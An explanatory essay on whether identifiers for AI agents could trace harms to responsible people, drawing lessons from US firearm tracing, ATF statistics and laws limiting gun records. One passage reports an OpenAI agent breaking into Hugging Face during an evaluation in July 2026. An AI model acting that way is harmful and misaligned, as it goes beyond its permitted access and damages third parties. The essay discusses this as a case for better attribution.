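# Whether Identifiers for AI Agents Can Work: Lessons from Firearm Tracing

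## What an identifier must do to lead to a responsible person

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, making purchases or running code, with little human direction. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have proposed giving agents persistent identifiers and putting detectable marks in what AI systems produce. They hope that when an agent does harm, someone can use the identifier to find a person or organisation that has to answer for it. American law has long tried to trace guns to responsible people in a similar way. The Gun Control Act of 1968 required makers and importers to put a serial number and other markings on every firearm, and required licensed dealers to record where each one went. Some states later built databases of test-fired cartridge cases, or passed laws calling for pistols that stamp a code on each case.

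Guns have been traced for a long time, but the use of identifiers for AI agents has barely begun. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the scientific evidence, describes the investigator's job after an incident as finding out which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. It concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the identity schemes on offer will work at scale. Guns offer some evidence on the general problem. A gun's serial number is a mark, an identifying sign carried by a thing or by what it leaves behind. A mark helps an inquiry only if there is also a record, the stored entry that links the mark to a person or organisation, and if somebody carries out a trace, the search that starts from the mark and follows the records to a name.

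The need for the record is even clearer for agents than for guns, because nobody can sue or imprison software. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note that AI agents are not legal entities and propose identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. They compare this to a licence plate, which links a car to a driver through a registry. The name need not be public, and a trusted intermediary could hold it until someone with authority asks for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the same distinction in legal terms between an identifier, which establishes that an agent was involved in an activity, and registration to a legal person, which establishes who answers for it.

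### The path of a gun and the path of an agent's action

A new gun sold in the United States usually passes from its maker or importer to a wholesaler, then to a retail dealer, and then to the first retail buyer. Every business along that path holds a federal licence and must log each gun it acquires and passes on. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that runs gun traces, explains in *Part II* (2023), an overview of its tracing centre, that the duties to mark guns and keep records together make a gun traceable as far as that first retail sale. The records usually end there. The buyer may resell the gun, give it away or lose it to a thief, and later owners appear in the records only if the gun passes through a licensed dealer again.

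In a 2016 survey of American prisoners, 90% of those who had a gun during their offence had not obtained it from a retail source (Bureau of Justice Statistics, *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*). So a trace will often lead to someone other than the person who used the gun.

An agent's action also follows a path, but through different parties. For example, a travel company might build a booking assistant on another firm's AI model. The firm that trained the model is the developer. The travel company is a deployer, an organisation that runs an AI system for users. A customer who asks for a hotel room is the user and usually also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. If the trip is for work, the principal may be the customer's employer. The customer's session, which has its own history, is an instance, or one running copy of the system. The hotel's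 booking site is the relying service, which receives the agent's request and may ask for the agent's identifier.

Real cases will be messier. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a household that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI comes to investigate unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one approved the connection. The paper separates "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI agents into lasting actors with their own goals so that the law can punish or reward them directly. Finding a responsible person requires only thin identification, but even that involves telling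 agents apart to some degree, or one agent's act will be attributed to another agent's principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents work with other companies' agents, therefore treats as foundational both a log of the whole chain of execution and identifiers that can distinguish one instance from an otherwise identical one.

Whether anybody holds such a log depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that an operator may control the agent's prompts, tools and surrounding machinery and still have to send every model call through the provider, which can log the call against an account. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Companies also host open-weight models for paying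 customers and keep account logs when they do, but when people run the model on machines they control, no provider logs the calls. People can now run capable models this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

Hosting also doesn't guarantee that an agent can be traced, because the harmed service can't see which account the traffic came from, and the provider, which can, doesn't see the harm. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected. The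 attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

An agent ID is meant to supply that link. It consists of an identifier for an agent or instance and attached information, which might include the deployer's name or a list of past incidents. In *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), the agent presents its ID to a service during the interaction. Watermarks and signed provenance instead travel with the output. A watermark is a statistical or hidden signal in AI output that software can later detect. Signed provenance is cryptographically signed information attached to a file, stating where the file came from. According to *IDs for AI Systems*, watermarks are meant to show that AI made something and carry no information about which system did, while signed provenance can point to an ID but isn't one itself.

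Gun identifiers have a similar division. Police need the gun to read its serial number, whereas a microstamp is a microscopic code that an engraved firing pin presses into the cartridge case, which the shooter may leave behind. But a semi-automatic pistol ejects a case with nearly every shot, while many harmful actions an agent can take, such as making an unwanted purchase or sending a flood of requests, produce no text or image that could hold a watermark.

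### The steps of a trace, and their product

For an investigator to trace a harm to a responsible person, the thing involved must carry a mark that survives, and someone must recover and read it. There must also be a record that the investigator can search, and the person it names must be of some use to the inquiry. The closest official precedent for this sequence is the United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace*, the 2005 agreement on illicit small arms, which has separate parts on marking, record-keeping and cooperation in tracing.

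Guns and agents have to be marked before anyone knows which ones will cause trouble. Many guns made before 1968 have no serial number. An agent's deployer would have to issue its ID, but when users run agents for themselves, there may be no deployer to do so.

To help marks survive, the United Nations agreement calls for them to be durable and, as far as technically possible, recoverable. It also calls for them to be placed on a part, such as the frame, whose destruction would leave the weapon permanently inoperable. This clever placement requirement has no obvious counterpart in software. A file can lose its metadata without being harmed, and an agent will generally work just as well without its ID unless the services it deals with require one.

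A trace can fail because no one recovered the identifier or read it correctly. Among the causes of failed traces listed in ATF's *Firearms Tracing Guide* (2011), the most common is an incomplete or inaccurate description of the gun, ahead of obliterated markings and lost paperwork. Similarly, an agent's ID does not help if the service that received the agent's request never asked for the ID, could not interpret it or deleted it the next day.

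The record step requires both that someone kept the entry and that the investigator has permission to see it. The United Nations agreement sets minimum retention periods of 30 years for manufacturing records and 20 years for all others, but it lets a state refuse a request on grounds such as confidentiality or national security. In the United States, ATF may trace a gun only for a law enforcement agency with a genuine criminal investigation. Logs of AI use raise both issues, because providers keep them for limited periods and they contain much private material.

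Finally, the name an identifier leads to must be useful to investigators. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, an urgent trace of the rifle left at the scene identified its original buyer. The buyer was the gunman, whom investigators had not yet identified, according to ATF (2026), and officers arrested him within hours. Other traces end with a straw purchaser, who bought the gun for someone else, or with a person who was not involved in the crime and can only serve as a witness. An agent's principal may likewise be the culprit, someone careless, or someone whose agent an attacker hijacked. *Untangling Attribution*, a 2010 paper by Clark and Landau on tracing internet attacks, quotes an FBI agent on the purpose of tracing: "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person." The paper also explains that the owner of a computer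 used in an attack may be another victim, because an attacker can take over one machine to attack another.

Write M for the event that the thing was marked, S that the mark survived, R that someone recovered and read it, F that a searchable record was found, and U that the person named was useful. Then, across all the harmful events of some kind,

P(useful lead) = P(M) × P(S | M) × P(R | M, S) × P(F | M, S, R) × P(U | M, S, R, F)

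The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the chance of passing one step among cases that passed every earlier step. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so a system whose marks rarely survive will rarely lead to a responsible person, even if its records are excellent.

The conditions matter because the steps are not independent. People who mean to commit crimes have more reason than others to grind off a serial number, so the formula should use the share of serial numbers that survive on guns used in crime, not on all guns. The same kind of dependence probably applies to agents. An operator who leaves an ID in place is likely to also have an account in a real name and a complete set of logs. The later factors may then be high only because the difficult cases dropped out earlier. A success rate for completed traces leaves out those cases.

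The formula counts only the absence of a lead as failure, but a stolen or forged mark can lead to the wrong person. Chan and colleagues warn that overreliance on agent IDs could bring false accusations against users who lack the means to defend themselves. The formula also leaves out investigators' other sources, such as payment records, network addresses and informants. In a hypothetical case of scam phone calls by AI agents, Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might save investigators time without making possible anything that was impossible before. Chocron and colleagues likewise consider existing methods sufficient for single incidents, and see the problem as the number of incidents that agents could generate.

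A system with a low product can still be useful. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023), a study of conflict between states, starts from the standard point that an attacker's expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the probability of correct attribution, then argues that the full effects are more complicated. In the simple version, a modest chance of being caught can deter if the penalty is heavy enough, but even a heavy penalty will do little to deter someone who can bring that chance close to zero by removing a mark.

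### Checking before an act and tracing after harm

An identifier can also be useful before anything goes wrong, when someone checks it to decide whether to allow an act. For example, a 2024 FBI rule lets licensed dealers check whether a gun offered for sale is in the national file of stolen firearms. The FBI announced in 2025 that it would begin providing this access, according to Bearing Arms' *NSSF* (2025), a news report based on a notice from the gun industry's trade association. The dealer needs to know only whether someone has reported the gun stolen, not who owned it.

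This use could be much larger for agents, because a service can check an agent's ID before it acts, while nobody can check a gun's serial number before it is fired. A bank could require a valid ID before it lets an agent move money. A missing ID, which would end a trace after a harm, would then be a reason to refuse the agent beforehand. Requiring and storing IDs can also improve a later trace, because it ensures that every agent the service admits has an ID, and that the ID has been read and will survive.

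It is unclear how many services would require IDs. Chan and colleagues point out that a site that also serves ordinary software would have trouble requiring them, because ordinary software has none. The 2024 proposal for agent IDs recommends that services still let agents without IDs use them, perhaps at a slower rate. It also acknowledges that a person could lend an ID to somebody else.

While harm is under way, after the initial check and before any investigation, an identifier can succeed without naming a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists support for intervention as one function of agent identity, alongside verifying a counterparty and attributing actions afterwards. Clark and Landau illustrate this with attacks that flood a website with traffic from many hijacked computers. Defenders need the addresses of enough of the machines quickly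 to stop the flood, and they can tolerate blocking an innocent one for a few minutes. Prosecutors can take longer, but they need to identify a person and have evidence that will stand up in court. An agent ID that leads only to a deployer with the power to shut the agent down would be enough for stopping the harm but might fall well short of what a prosecution requires.

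## How American gun tracing works and what it finds

Police usually ask for a trace once they have the gun. ATF publishes detailed figures on how often a gun's markings and sales records lead to a name, but much less on what police do with the names.

### The duties behind a trace

The Gun Control Act of 1968 created duties to mark guns and keep records of them. ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) lists the markings needed for a trace: the maker, the model, if any, the calibre or gauge, and a serial number on the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. Tracing an imported gun also requires the importer's name and location and the country of origin. Investigators need all of this information because two makers may use the same serial number.

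A licensee's log must show when each gun arrived and from whom, and when it left and to whom. The log identifies the recipient by name and licence number if it is a licensed business, or by name and address if it is a member of the public. The dealer also keeps a federal form, Form 4473, for each sale to the public, and a successful trace usually ends when someone finds that form.

In 1994 Congress set a 24-hour deadline for licensees to answer trace requests. If a business fails to answer, ATF can order it to hand over its last three years of records and send new ones every month. ATF says compliance has been good enough that it has not issued such an order since 2002. A business that closes without a successor must send its records to ATF within 30 days.

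### From a recovered gun to a buyer

Suppose police find a pistol in a car and want to know where it came from. An officer enters its description in eTrace, ATF's online system, which received about 91% of trace requests in 2021. The request goes to ATF's National Tracing Center, the only office in the country that traces crime guns. Staff check the description against reference tables. Officers misidentify the gun in about 30% of requests, though staff can correct most of these errors.

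The centre then checks the pistol against its existing records. Another police force may have asked about the same gun, or a dealer may have reported it stolen. Dealers must also tell ATF when one person buys two or more handguns within five business days. If the pistol appears in one of those reports, the centre already has the buyer's and dealer's names and can skip the remaining steps.

If nothing matches, the centre starts with the maker, because the law bars a central registry of gun owners. The maker's records show which wholesaler received the gun, the wholesaler's records show which retail dealer received it, and the dealer finds the form with the buyer's details. Many large makers, importers and wholesalers now let the centre search their sales records directly by serial number. The data stay with the company, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center*, a fact sheet updated in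 November 2026. The centre used this service more than 310,000 times in 2021.

A closed dealer cannot answer a request, so the centre has to search the records the dealer sent in. As of June 2025, it held about 1.3 billion images of records and was receiving about 6.8 million more records each month, according to ATF's proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). Staff cannot search the images by a person's name or by text recognition. The Trace (2016), a news outlet that covers gun violence, described them searching the scans by hand. The centre used closed dealers' records to complete 46% of the requests it received in 2022 and 2023, according to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*.

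In the 2025 fiscal year, about 51,000 successful traces relied on records more than 20 years old. ATF has proposed that it and the gun trade keep most records for only 20 or 30 years. It notes that the share of traces that rely on such old records has fallen from about 27% in 2014 to 11%. But the number of these traces has hardly changed, because the total number of traces has more than doubled. In *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, an article for a news site run by the gun-control group Everytown, Parsons (2026) objects that destroying the records would permanently remove the leads they provide.

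If the first retail buyer sold or pawned the pistol to a dealer who resold it, the second sale has its own form. To find that form, the centre has to know which dealer to ask. A programme that collects such information from dealers helped with about 6% of requests in 2021.

The average trace took 16 days in 2021, up from 5 in 2012, and the median rose from about 3 days to 10. Over the same period, requests rose by 64% while the centre's staff stayed at around 360. The centre can finish an urgent trace within hours, but police marked only about 1% of requests as urgent between 2017 and 2021, according to ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024). Each request cost the centre about $58 in 2021, not counting what the gun trade spends on keeping records.

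### How often a trace finds a buyer

The centre received 654,879 requests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. In October 2026 ATF, defending its own programme, stated that roughly 75% of requests produce a lead that police can use to solve crimes. It described a lead as "a name, a location, a connection to other crimes", but did not explain how it had counted. The figure is very close to the share of requests that identify a purchaser, which was 75.5% in fiscal 2024 and 73% in fiscal 2025, so it probably counts the names the centre found, whether or not they helped anyone.

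ATF's other published rates differ mainly because they count different things.

| What counts as success | Among which requests | Source and period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre confirms the maker or importer | All requests | ATF, 2021 | 84% |
| The centre identifies a purchaser | Guns recovered in the United States | ATF, 2017–2021 | 77% |
| The centre identifies a purchaser | Guns recovered in the United States | ATF, 2023 | 80% |
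| The centre identifies a purchaser | All requests | ATF, fiscal 2025 | 73% |

The 84% includes traces that got no further than the factory. The last row includes duplicate requests and requests from foreign police, which probably explains why its figure is lower than the two above it. In *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*, Asher (2026) calculates from ATF's annual data that the share of guns traced successfully passed 80% for the first time in 2025.

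For guns recovered from 2017 to 2021, ATF's tracing centre could not identify a purchaser in about 23% of cases. Of all the guns police submitted, according to ATF, 7.2% had an incomplete or invalid description and 5.0% had a missing dealer record. Another 3.4% were too old to trace, many because they predated the 1968 act, and 2.5% had a partial or removed serial number. The remaining failures included guns that had gone to the military, the police or other government bodies. Bad descriptions and missing records together stopped almost five times as many traces as partial or removed serial numbers did.

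Bad descriptions spoiled 14% of all requests in 2000 and 9% in 2021, an improvement that ATF credits partly to training police. Missing records are harder to fix from a distance. A 2015 inspection found that one Arkansas dealer had not recorded the sale of thousands of guns. The Trace reports that this dealer accounted for 98% of the guns missing in the state that year. ATF did 8,472 compliance inspections in fiscal 2025, when there were 127,739 active licensees. The violation it cited most often, more than 40,000 times, was failing to keep an accurate, complete and timely log of guns received and sold.

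All these rates cover only guns that police recovered and chose to submit for tracing. Police can't trace a gun that the shooter takes away. By August 2024, just over 55% of American law enforcement agencies had enrolled in the online system, according to ATF, and not all enrolled agencies submit every gun. Many of the guns they submit have no known link to a shooting. Asher notes that the largest categories are guns under investigation, illegal possession, other weapon offences and found guns, while violent crimes account for nearly 10%. ATF warns that traced guns may not be representative of all the guns that offenders use.

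### Highland Park and Atlanta

After the Highland Park shooting of July 2022, a single trace, led by ATF's Chicago office, was enough to identify the gunman as Robert Crimo III. Officers arrested him within hours, and in April 2025 a court sentenced him to life in prison. The trace succeeded because the rifle was at the scene, its markings were legible, the sale was on record and the gunman had bought the rifle himself.

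In *What People Need to Understand About ATF's New Tracing Factsheet*, a critique for the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, Knighton (2026) objects that ATF's examples all concern people who bought their own guns. Knighton also argues that the trace after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024 at most sped up an identification. ATF's account of Butler gives this some support. The trace named a purchaser, and additional intelligence allowed ATF to identify the gunman while agents were on their way to the interview.

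But speed matters a lot while a gunman is at large. After a shooting in Los Angeles County killed eleven people in January 2023, California's system returned no results for a gun police had recovered. ATF's trace identified the suspect and matched him to a vehicle, which officers located the next day.

Knighton counts only one arrest among the examples, which overlooks the Atlanta case. That investigation, which ATF dates to September 2023, began when a licensed dealer reported that young men were paying cash for military-style weapons in bulk. Tracing led agents to other dealers who had sold the same kind of weapon, and from there to more straw purchasers. Agents traced about 116 guns. The investigation eventually led to an organisation that smuggled guns into Mexico for cartels. Its head was directing it from a Georgia state prison. Prosecutors charged nine people, and by October 2026 five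 were serving federal sentences.

Most of those traces, on their own, would probably have ended with a straw purchaser who could claim to have sold or lost the gun. Together they showed a pattern of purchases that was much harder to explain away. Both cases come from ATF's own publicity, and for Atlanta ATF does not separate the traces' contribution from that of the dealer's tip and other evidence. The investigation might have started much later without the tip.

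### What many traces show together

Patterns across traces can point to trafficking even when no single trace does. The measure investigators use most is time-to-crime, the time between a gun's last known retail sale and its recovery by police. If police recover a gun soon after its sale, the buyer is more likely to have bought it for someone else, and ATF treats a time-to-crime under three years as a possible sign of trafficking.

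According to ATF, the median time-to-crime fell from 4.2 years in 2017 to 2.1 in 2021, then rose to 2.9 in 2023. The share of recovered guns that had been sold within the previous year rose from 20% in 2019 to 32% in 2021, then fell back to 20%. Americans bought far more guns than usual in 2020 and 2021, so there were more new guns to recover, and it would be a mistake to read these figures as a rise and fall in trafficking. Asher links the change to the surge in sales, and finds in data through 2025 that recently bought guns still make up a smaller share than at the peak.

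ATF has also used time-to-crime to estimate how much theft contributes to the supply of crime guns. ATF reasons that thieves don't know a gun's age before they steal it, so if theft were the main source, the ages of crime guns should roughly match the ages of all guns sold. But 6.7% of the guns sold between 2003 and 2022 were sold in 2022, compared with 22% of the traced guns from those years that police recovered in 2023. Guns about a year old were therefore about 3.3 times as common among traced guns as among guns sold. ATF concludes that people who divert guns soon after a retail sale are a prominent source of crime guns.

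The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison has weaknesses. Older guns are harder to trace, so traced guns are newer, on average, than crime guns overall. Owners may keep a new pistol in a car or a bedside drawer, where a thief can find it, and leave an old hunting rifle in a safe. Some recent buyers also commit crimes with their own guns.

Investigations provide more direct evidence about straw purchases. Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence*, drawing on an ATF study of more than 10,000 trafficking investigations, reports that straw purchases and unlicensed dealing were the two leading methods and together accounted for more than half of trafficked guns. In a 2022 case, a member of a trafficking group bought about 23 nearly identical Glock pistols from a single Mississippi dealer in five transactions over roughly three months. The group moved more than 60 guns to the Chicago area,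 and some turned up in crimes a day after they were bought. Reports of multiple sales are meant to expose this kind of buying. Almost 10% of the guns traced to a purchaser in 2023 had been part of a multiple sale.

Everytown also uses time-to-crime to estimate that traffickers diverted more than 930,000 of the guns sold between 2017 and 2023. That estimate deserves less confidence, because a short time-to-crime alone isn't enough to tell whether a gun was bought by a straw purchaser, stolen soon after the sale, or used in a crime by its original buyer.

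Traces are also concentrated among a small number of dealers. Everytown found that dealers in 25 cities were the source of 209,748 crime guns over five years, or 14% of all traces nationwide. Jonesboro, Georgia, with about 4,000 residents, ranked eleventh in the country, probably because of one prolific dealer that closed in 2023. Everytown picked out 155 dealers in the 25 cities for closer attention.

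Raw trace counts can be unfair to large shops, however. The Smoking Gun, Everytown's news site, reports that 15% of licensed dealers make 90% of retail sales, so a small number of dealers would account for most traces even if every dealer were equally careful. Traces per gun sold and the share of a dealer's guns that police recover quickly would both be better measures, as long as the comparison of recovery times accounts for what the dealer sells. Between 2017 and 2021, police recovered 36% of traced used guns within a year of sale, compared with 24% of new ones, according to The Smoking Gun, so a pawnshop will tend to look worse than a shop that sells only new guns.

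ATF used to act on such patterns. If 25 or more of the guns traced to a dealer in a year had been recovered by police within three years of sale, the dealer had to report the used guns it took in, without naming any buyers. In 2021 these reports helped the centre complete 17,396 traces. ATF has since ended the programme, and with it lost a way to spot problem dealers and a source of records on used guns.

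### When the buyer is not the offender

Critics of tracing often point out that most criminals don't buy their guns from a dealer, and both the 2016 federal survey of prisoners and trace data support this. According to ATF, of the guns traced to a purchaser in 2022 and 2023, police found about 13% with that purchaser and 56% with someone else. Police had not linked the other 31% to anyone. Excluding those guns, the purchaser was the possessor only 19% of the time.

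Even when the buyer is not the offender, a trace can identify the person who first bought the gun from a licensed dealer. Police can then ask that person who received it next, as The Trace describes, and repeat the question with each later owner. How well this works depends on how many owners there have been and whether they are willing to talk. Someone who recently bought five identical pistols is a more promising lead than someone whose only revolver was stolen fifteen years ago, who may have nothing useful to add.

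The buyer matters most when the offender could not have passed a background check and needed someone else to buy the gun. In the trafficking investigations that Everytown reviewed, agents identified a final recipient in 46% of cases, and nearly 88% of those recipients were legally barred from buying a gun. Anyone who knowingly buys a gun for such a person commits a crime and may do it again, so the buyer is worth finding even if the trace does not help the case that prompted it.

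### Whether tracing solves or prevents crime

ATF states that traces are critical in solving thousands of crimes a year, but gives no count and no comparison with similar cases in which police did not trace the gun. If "thousands" means 5,000, that would be less than 1% of requests, at a cost of about $6,400 per crime solved if the centre's budget is still near its 2021 level of $32 million. Such a low rate would not show that tracing is ineffective, because police already have their suspect in many possession cases, and there may be no crime to solve when a gun is found in a park. The cost would also be small for solving a murder. But these estimates depend on ATF's undefined number and its judgement of when a trace was critical.

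A better test would compare clearance rates, the shares of reported crimes that police solve, between cases with and without traces. Police can trace only the guns they recover, and cases with a recovered gun are probably easier to solve anyway, so the comparison would have to adjust for that. Agencies began joining the online system in 2003, and researchers could also check whether their clearance rates changed after they joined. But agencies that joined early may have been better run to begin with, and some had already been sending requests by post or fax for years.

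Tracing's effect on overall crime is even harder to isolate. Everytown notes that ATF's tougher approach to traffickers and dealers in the early 2020s, which relied on this kind of intelligence, coincided with some of the steepest falls in gun violence in US history. Annual gun sales also fell over much of that period, and the timing alone is not enough to tell how much of the fall in violence, if any, came from tracing.

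## Laws that restrict gun records and their use

A central register of gun owners would make most traces quicker, because the tracing centre could look up a serial number instead of tracing the gun from maker to wholesaler to dealer. The United States has a federal register of machine guns, silencers and a few other weapons, but none for ordinary guns. Congress has passed several laws to prevent such a register, and since 2003 it has also restricted who may see the results of traces.

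### Why there is no general register

The Gun Control Act of 1968 left sales records with the businesses that sold the guns. This was meant to let police trace crime guns without the government holding the records, according to *Firearms Data* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

In 1978 ATF proposed that licensees report most of their transactions every quarter. The reports would have left out retail buyers' names and addresses, but opponents feared they would lead to a registration system. Congress responded with a rider, a condition attached to a spending bill, that barred ATF from spending money to carry out the proposal or to consolidate or centralise licensees' records. Congress renewed the ban on centralising records every year and in 1993 extended it to any portion of the records. It made the ban permanent in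 the spending act for fiscal 2012.

The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 limits what ATF can require. Under the U.S. Code (2018), regulations issued after the act may not require licensees to transfer their records, or any of the contents, to a federal, state or local government facility. They also may not set up a system for registering guns, their owners or their sales. The same passage does not change the government's power to ask about a particular gun during a criminal investigation, so tracing can continue.

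These limits apply to federal regulators, but a state can still keep sales records under its own laws. California does, and *Predicting Short Time-to-Crime Guns* used the state's records of transactions from 2010 to 2021 to study which guns were likely to be recovered by police soon after they were sold.

### Closed dealers' records and the 2016 audit

The 1986 act also confirmed a large exception by writing into statute an existing rule that dealers who close without a successor must send their records to the government. The Senate's version of the bill would have barred the government from keeping these records in one place or entering them into a computer, but Congress dropped that provision. In 1996 Congress barred ATF from retrieving closed dealers' records electronically by name or personal identification code, and that ban is now also permanent.

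ATF complies by keeping the records as images that staff can't search by text, and it converts electronic files from closed dealers into such images. GAO found that staff used a licence number and dates to narrow down the images, then sometimes skimmed thousands of pages to find one gun. In 2016 ATF had indexed only about 1% of the records by serial number, although Parsons describes the archive as searchable that way.

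The archive held 297 million images in May 2016 and has more than quadrupled since. Vespa (2026) reports in *GOP Congressman Wants to Know Why the ATF Essentially Has a Gun*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, that Representative Michael Cloud has challenged what the article calls an illegal database with 1.4 billion records on gun owners. The 1.4 billion figure is misleading because some sales take up several images and some images list many guns. ATF told GAO that it did not know how many guns the images covered.

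Members of Congress had asked GAO to check whether ATF was obeying the rider. ATF had 25 data systems related to guns, 16 of which contained information about retail buyers. The auditors examined four that the tracing centre used. They read the rider as allowing ATF to centralise records only as far as a specific duty under the gun laws required. Under this test, the archive of record images from closed dealers was legal, but two other collections were not.

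One collection, on a server at the tracing centre, held sales data from eight makers, importers and wholesalers that had gone out of business. Staff could search it only by exact serial number, and ATF considered it more efficient than the images. But officials said they could have reconfigured the server to search any field, including those with buyers' details. The other collection came from a programme near the Mexican border between 2007 and 2009. Inspectors listed used guns, mostly at pawnbrokers, of the kinds that drug cartels favoured. They did not record buyers, but the guns had no link to a criminal investigation. About 3% of the guns (373) later turned up in traces. ATF's lawyers stopped the programme in 2009, but the agency did not delete the data until March 2016, during the audit, when it also deleted the data on the server.

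GAO also found that ATF had not consistently deleted names from reports of multiple sales within two years, as its own policy required, and still held more than 10,000 of them. Senator Grassley, who had requested the audit, later wrote to GAO that it revealed "numerous instances" of failure to comply with the rider. Although the auditors found breaches, they did not find a register of owners that staff could search by name in any of the four systems.

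Opponents of a register worry less about how ATF uses its records today than about how a future government might use them. They argue that a list of owners would make large-scale gun confiscation possible. This worry has some basis, since only ATF's settings prevented searches of the server by buyer. Companies at that level of the trade rarely sell to individuals, however, and the image archive names far more people. Software that reads scanned text is now cheap, so the law is the main barrier to searching the archive by name. Parsons considers the law a sufficient safeguard and counts four federal provisions against a register. Gun-rights groups do not trust those provisions to hold and would prefer that the government not have the records at all.

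### Who may see trace data

The Tiahrt amendments, named after Representative Todd Tiahrt, restrict what ATF and police can do with trace results. They began in 2003 as riders to ATF's annual funding. According to Giffords, a gun-control group, the original version barred ATF from giving trace data to the public and limited law enforcement agencies to data for a specific investigation or prosecution. It also covered reports of multiple handgun sales. Related provisions prohibit ATF from requiring dealers to submit their inventories, and they require the FBI to destroy records of approved buyers within 24 hours. Without that deadline, records from background checks could gradually become the list of gun owners that Congress has tried to prevent.

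Congress later loosened the limits on statistics. The version for fiscal 2008 explicitly allows ATF to release aggregate data on gun trafficking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2009). ATF can therefore publish national figures on time-to-crime, for example, without releasing the individual traces behind them. The 2012 spending act made most of the restrictions permanent. It lets police forces and prosecutors receive trace data but bars them from knowingly disclosing the data to the public. It also makes the data inadmissible in civil lawsuits, so a victim who sues a dealer can't use them as evidence.

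In 2009 a coalition of 210 mayors, led by Michael Bloomberg of New York, wanted Congress to repeal the rider. ATF and the Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, wanted to keep it.

The main law enforcement argument for keeping trace data secret is that releasing it could expose investigations. NRA-ILA (2013), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, gives the hypothetical example of a suspected trafficker who searches published traces for straw purchasers he has used or guns he has sold. The results could lead him to the officers, informants and witnesses in his case.

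This is a good reason not to publish individual traces while a case is open, but a weaker reason to withhold delayed yearly totals for each dealer, which would not name a buyer or an officer. Dealers already learn about many traces because the centre has to ask them for the sales record. ATF also has a more targeted protection. Its agents can flag a gun that police have not yet recovered and tell the centre not to give the trace result to any force that later finds it. About 14% of the guns agents flagged from fiscal 2010 to 2015 had this restriction.

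The gun trade also objects that people have used trace data to "name-and-shame" dealers who had sold guns lawfully. NSSF, the industry's trade association, repeated this complaint in its *Comment on Proposed Information Collection Activities* (2025), when ATF sought to renew its trace request form. Raw trace counts can be unfair to large shops in this way, but secrecy also rules out publishing the fairer measure, traces per gun sold.

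NSSF asked ATF to print a warning on the form that federal law prohibits the knowing and public disclosure of "any" data from the tracing system. The proposed wording is broader than the law, which allows aggregate statistics. NSSF also asked ATF to explain how it controls access and audits the logs of trace requests, and to cut off agencies that misuse the system. Both steps would be useful whether or not Congress keeps the disclosure rules. GAO had found a defect in a related ATF database that let agents see more of buyers' details than ATF policy allowed.

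### The Milwaukee study

Research on a gun store in the Milwaukee area suggests that public disclosure of trace data may serve a legitimate purpose, because dealers may be more careful when outsiders can see where crime guns come from. NSSF argues in its comment that disclosure serves no such purpose.

Daniel Webster and colleagues examined guns that Milwaukee police had recovered and ATF had traced from 1996 to 2006. They counted a gun as diverted if police recovered it from someone other than the legal buyer within a year of its retail sale, according to Security Today's *Study* (2012), a news report on the research. They compared diversions before and after the federal changes of 2003, which shielded dealers from the release of trace data and gave them other protections. After the changes, the number of diverted guns that the store had sold rose 203%, to about three times the earlier level.

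The researchers also looked at a 14-month period in which the store did not sell "junk guns", a term for cheap, low-quality handguns. Diversions of guns it had sold fell by 68%, while diversions of guns sold by other dealers rose by 43%. A store's choice of what to sell can greatly affect how many of its guns are diverted, although some of the demand probably moved elsewhere. The percentages start from different totals, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the effect on the whole city.

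The 203% rise is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy in particular. It comes from a single store, and the store's management, its customers or local policing could have changed at about the same time. The new protections also took effect together, so the study can't separate the effect of hiding trace data from the effects of the others. The data source also changed. Because of the Tiahrt restrictions, the researchers had to get their data for 2003 to 2006 from the Milwaukee police, and some of the rise could come from differences in how the two sets of records were kept. Security Today's headline says federal policy "prompted" the increase, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that.

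A stronger study would follow many dealers in several cities and compare those whose trace counts became public with similar dealers whose counts did not. The restrictions make such a study hard. Even the California researchers, who had their state's sales records, could not obtain ATF's trace results and cited the Tiahrt amendments as the reason.

### Funding, retention and pending bills in late 2026

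In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut ATF's budget by 29%, to $1.157 billion for fiscal 2026, and to merge the agency into the Drug Enforcement Administration. The request would have cut ATF from 5,136 budgeted positions to 3,671, according to a 2025 report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the plan. In November 2026 ATF still had its own director, Robert Cekada. He said that month's midterm elections would not change the agency's course (Knighton, 2026, *Cekada*).

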